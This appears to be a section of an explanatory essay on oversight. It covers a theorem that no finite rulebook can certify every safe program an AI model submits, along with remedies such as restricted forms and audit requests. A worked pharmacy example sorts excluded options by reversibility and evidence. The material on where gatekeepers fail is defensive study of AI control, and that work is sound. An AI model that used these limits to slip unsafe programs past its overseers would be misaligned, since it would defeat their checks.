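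### Safe programs that no rulebook certifies

More evidence would correct most of the mistakes described so far, if the overseer could get it safely. Pérez-Acle proves that some safe options stay excluded for a different reason. In the proof, a gatekeeper reads each program that an AI assistant submits and decides whether it may run. Its rulebook is finite, and a machine must be able to check the evidence for each approval in finite time. No such rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

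The proof uses programs that first try to solve a puzzle and perform a forbidden operation only if they succeed. Such a program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. If a rulebook approved all the safe programs and no others, we could use it to identify every computation that never finishes, which Turing's work on the halting problem showed is impossible. One such program searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that no such number exists. The program passed every test of up to a million steps, but nobody can certify it as safe without proving the conjecture.

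The missing programs needn't be much longer than the rulebook. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for its own approval and performs the forbidden operation if it finds it. A sound rulebook can never approve this program, so the program never performs the operation and is safe. The gatekeeper can add a rule to approve it, but the same construction then produces another safe program that the longer rulebook leaves out.

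More trials wouldn't help here, because the gatekeeper in the theorem accepts only proof that a program is safe. A trial can show that a program is unsafe, but however many steps go well, the next could perform the forbidden operation. The bicycle seller's case is different because each ordinary message makes it more likely that she is safe, and the platform will accept a high probability.

A related experiment produced wrongful exclusions that longer tests didn't remove. A program counted as safe if it published the same output whatever secret it was given. The test ran each program with two secrets and compared the outputs when time ran out. Some safe programs published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so one output was always longer and the test rejected them. With tests of 64 steps or more, this happened to 0.03% to 0.37% of the safe programs, depending on program length,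 and the share didn't fall as the tests got longer.

The theorem applies to rules about the visible behaviour of programs that can perform any computation and have no fixed limit on running time. It concerns the worst case, and ordinary programs are usually much easier to check. Among all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions, every unsafe program performed the forbidden operation by its sixth step, and reliable checks certified 98.2% of the programs as safe or unsafe.

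The remedy is to change what the gatekeeper has to check. It can approve only programs written in a restricted form, which excludes some safe programs but makes checking easy. It can set a time limit, although a checker that is always right may then take about as long as running the program. It can also let the program run and intercept the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle recommends requiring an observable action, such as asking for an audit before changing a file, because a finite record can prove that the program did it.

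### Sorting four excluded options

A designer with a list of exclusions can start by asking whether the harm is reversible and how strong the original evidence was. Suppose an online pharmacy's overseer has excluded four options, with invented figures:

| Excluded option | Is the harm reversible? | Evidence behind the exclusion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments under $50 from new customers | Yes, through a refund | 3 of 20 payments were fraudulent | Release at random |
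| An agent that removes duplicate customer records | Not in the live database | 1 bad run in 12, with an older model | Test in isolation |
| Answers about combining medicines | No | A rule from before launch, with no cases | Ask a human |
| A battery-powered heating pad from one supplier | No | 6 of 200 caught fire in a laboratory | Leave excluded, with a dated reason |

**Card payments.** Twenty payments are weak evidence of the fraud rate, which could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. If the overseer blocks 4,000 such payments a month and releases 5% of them at random, the pharmacy learns whether 200 of them were fraudulent. It can lose at most $10,000 on those payments, and would lose about $1,500 if 15% were fraudulent. At that fraud rate, the 200 results would narrow the estimate to within about five percentage points.

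**Duplicate records.** Lost records may be gone for good, but engineers can test the current model on a copy of the database. Even 300 clean runs wouldn't rule out occasional mistakes, so when the agent first works on live data, the pharmacy's staff should be able to restore deleted records for 30 days.

The pharmacy has no evidence that the agent's answers about medicines are dangerous, but it can't test them on customers or reliably predict what customers would do with them. The agent should draft each answer, and a pharmacist should approve or correct it before the customer sees it. Once the pharmacist has approved many answers, the agent could answer very similar questions alone and refer unfamiliar ones. This is only as safe as the pharmacist's judgement and the software's measure of similarity, which could treat two questions as alike when they differ by one word but need opposite answers.

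The evidence against the heating pad is strong, and the harm could be fatal. At the rate seen in the laboratory, 1,000 pads would cause about 30 fires. The overseer should record the reason for the exclusion and the conditions for reviewing it: "3 March 2026: 6 of 200 pads caught fire. Review if the supplier changes the battery, or by 3 March 2027." New evidence can lift the exclusion, but reaching the review date doesn't put the pad back on sale. If the supplier sends a new design, the laboratory should test it before any customer gets one. Even if 300 pads were tested without a fire, there could still be up to ten fires per 1,000 customers, so the pharmacy would also need a physical reason to believe that the new battery can't overheat.
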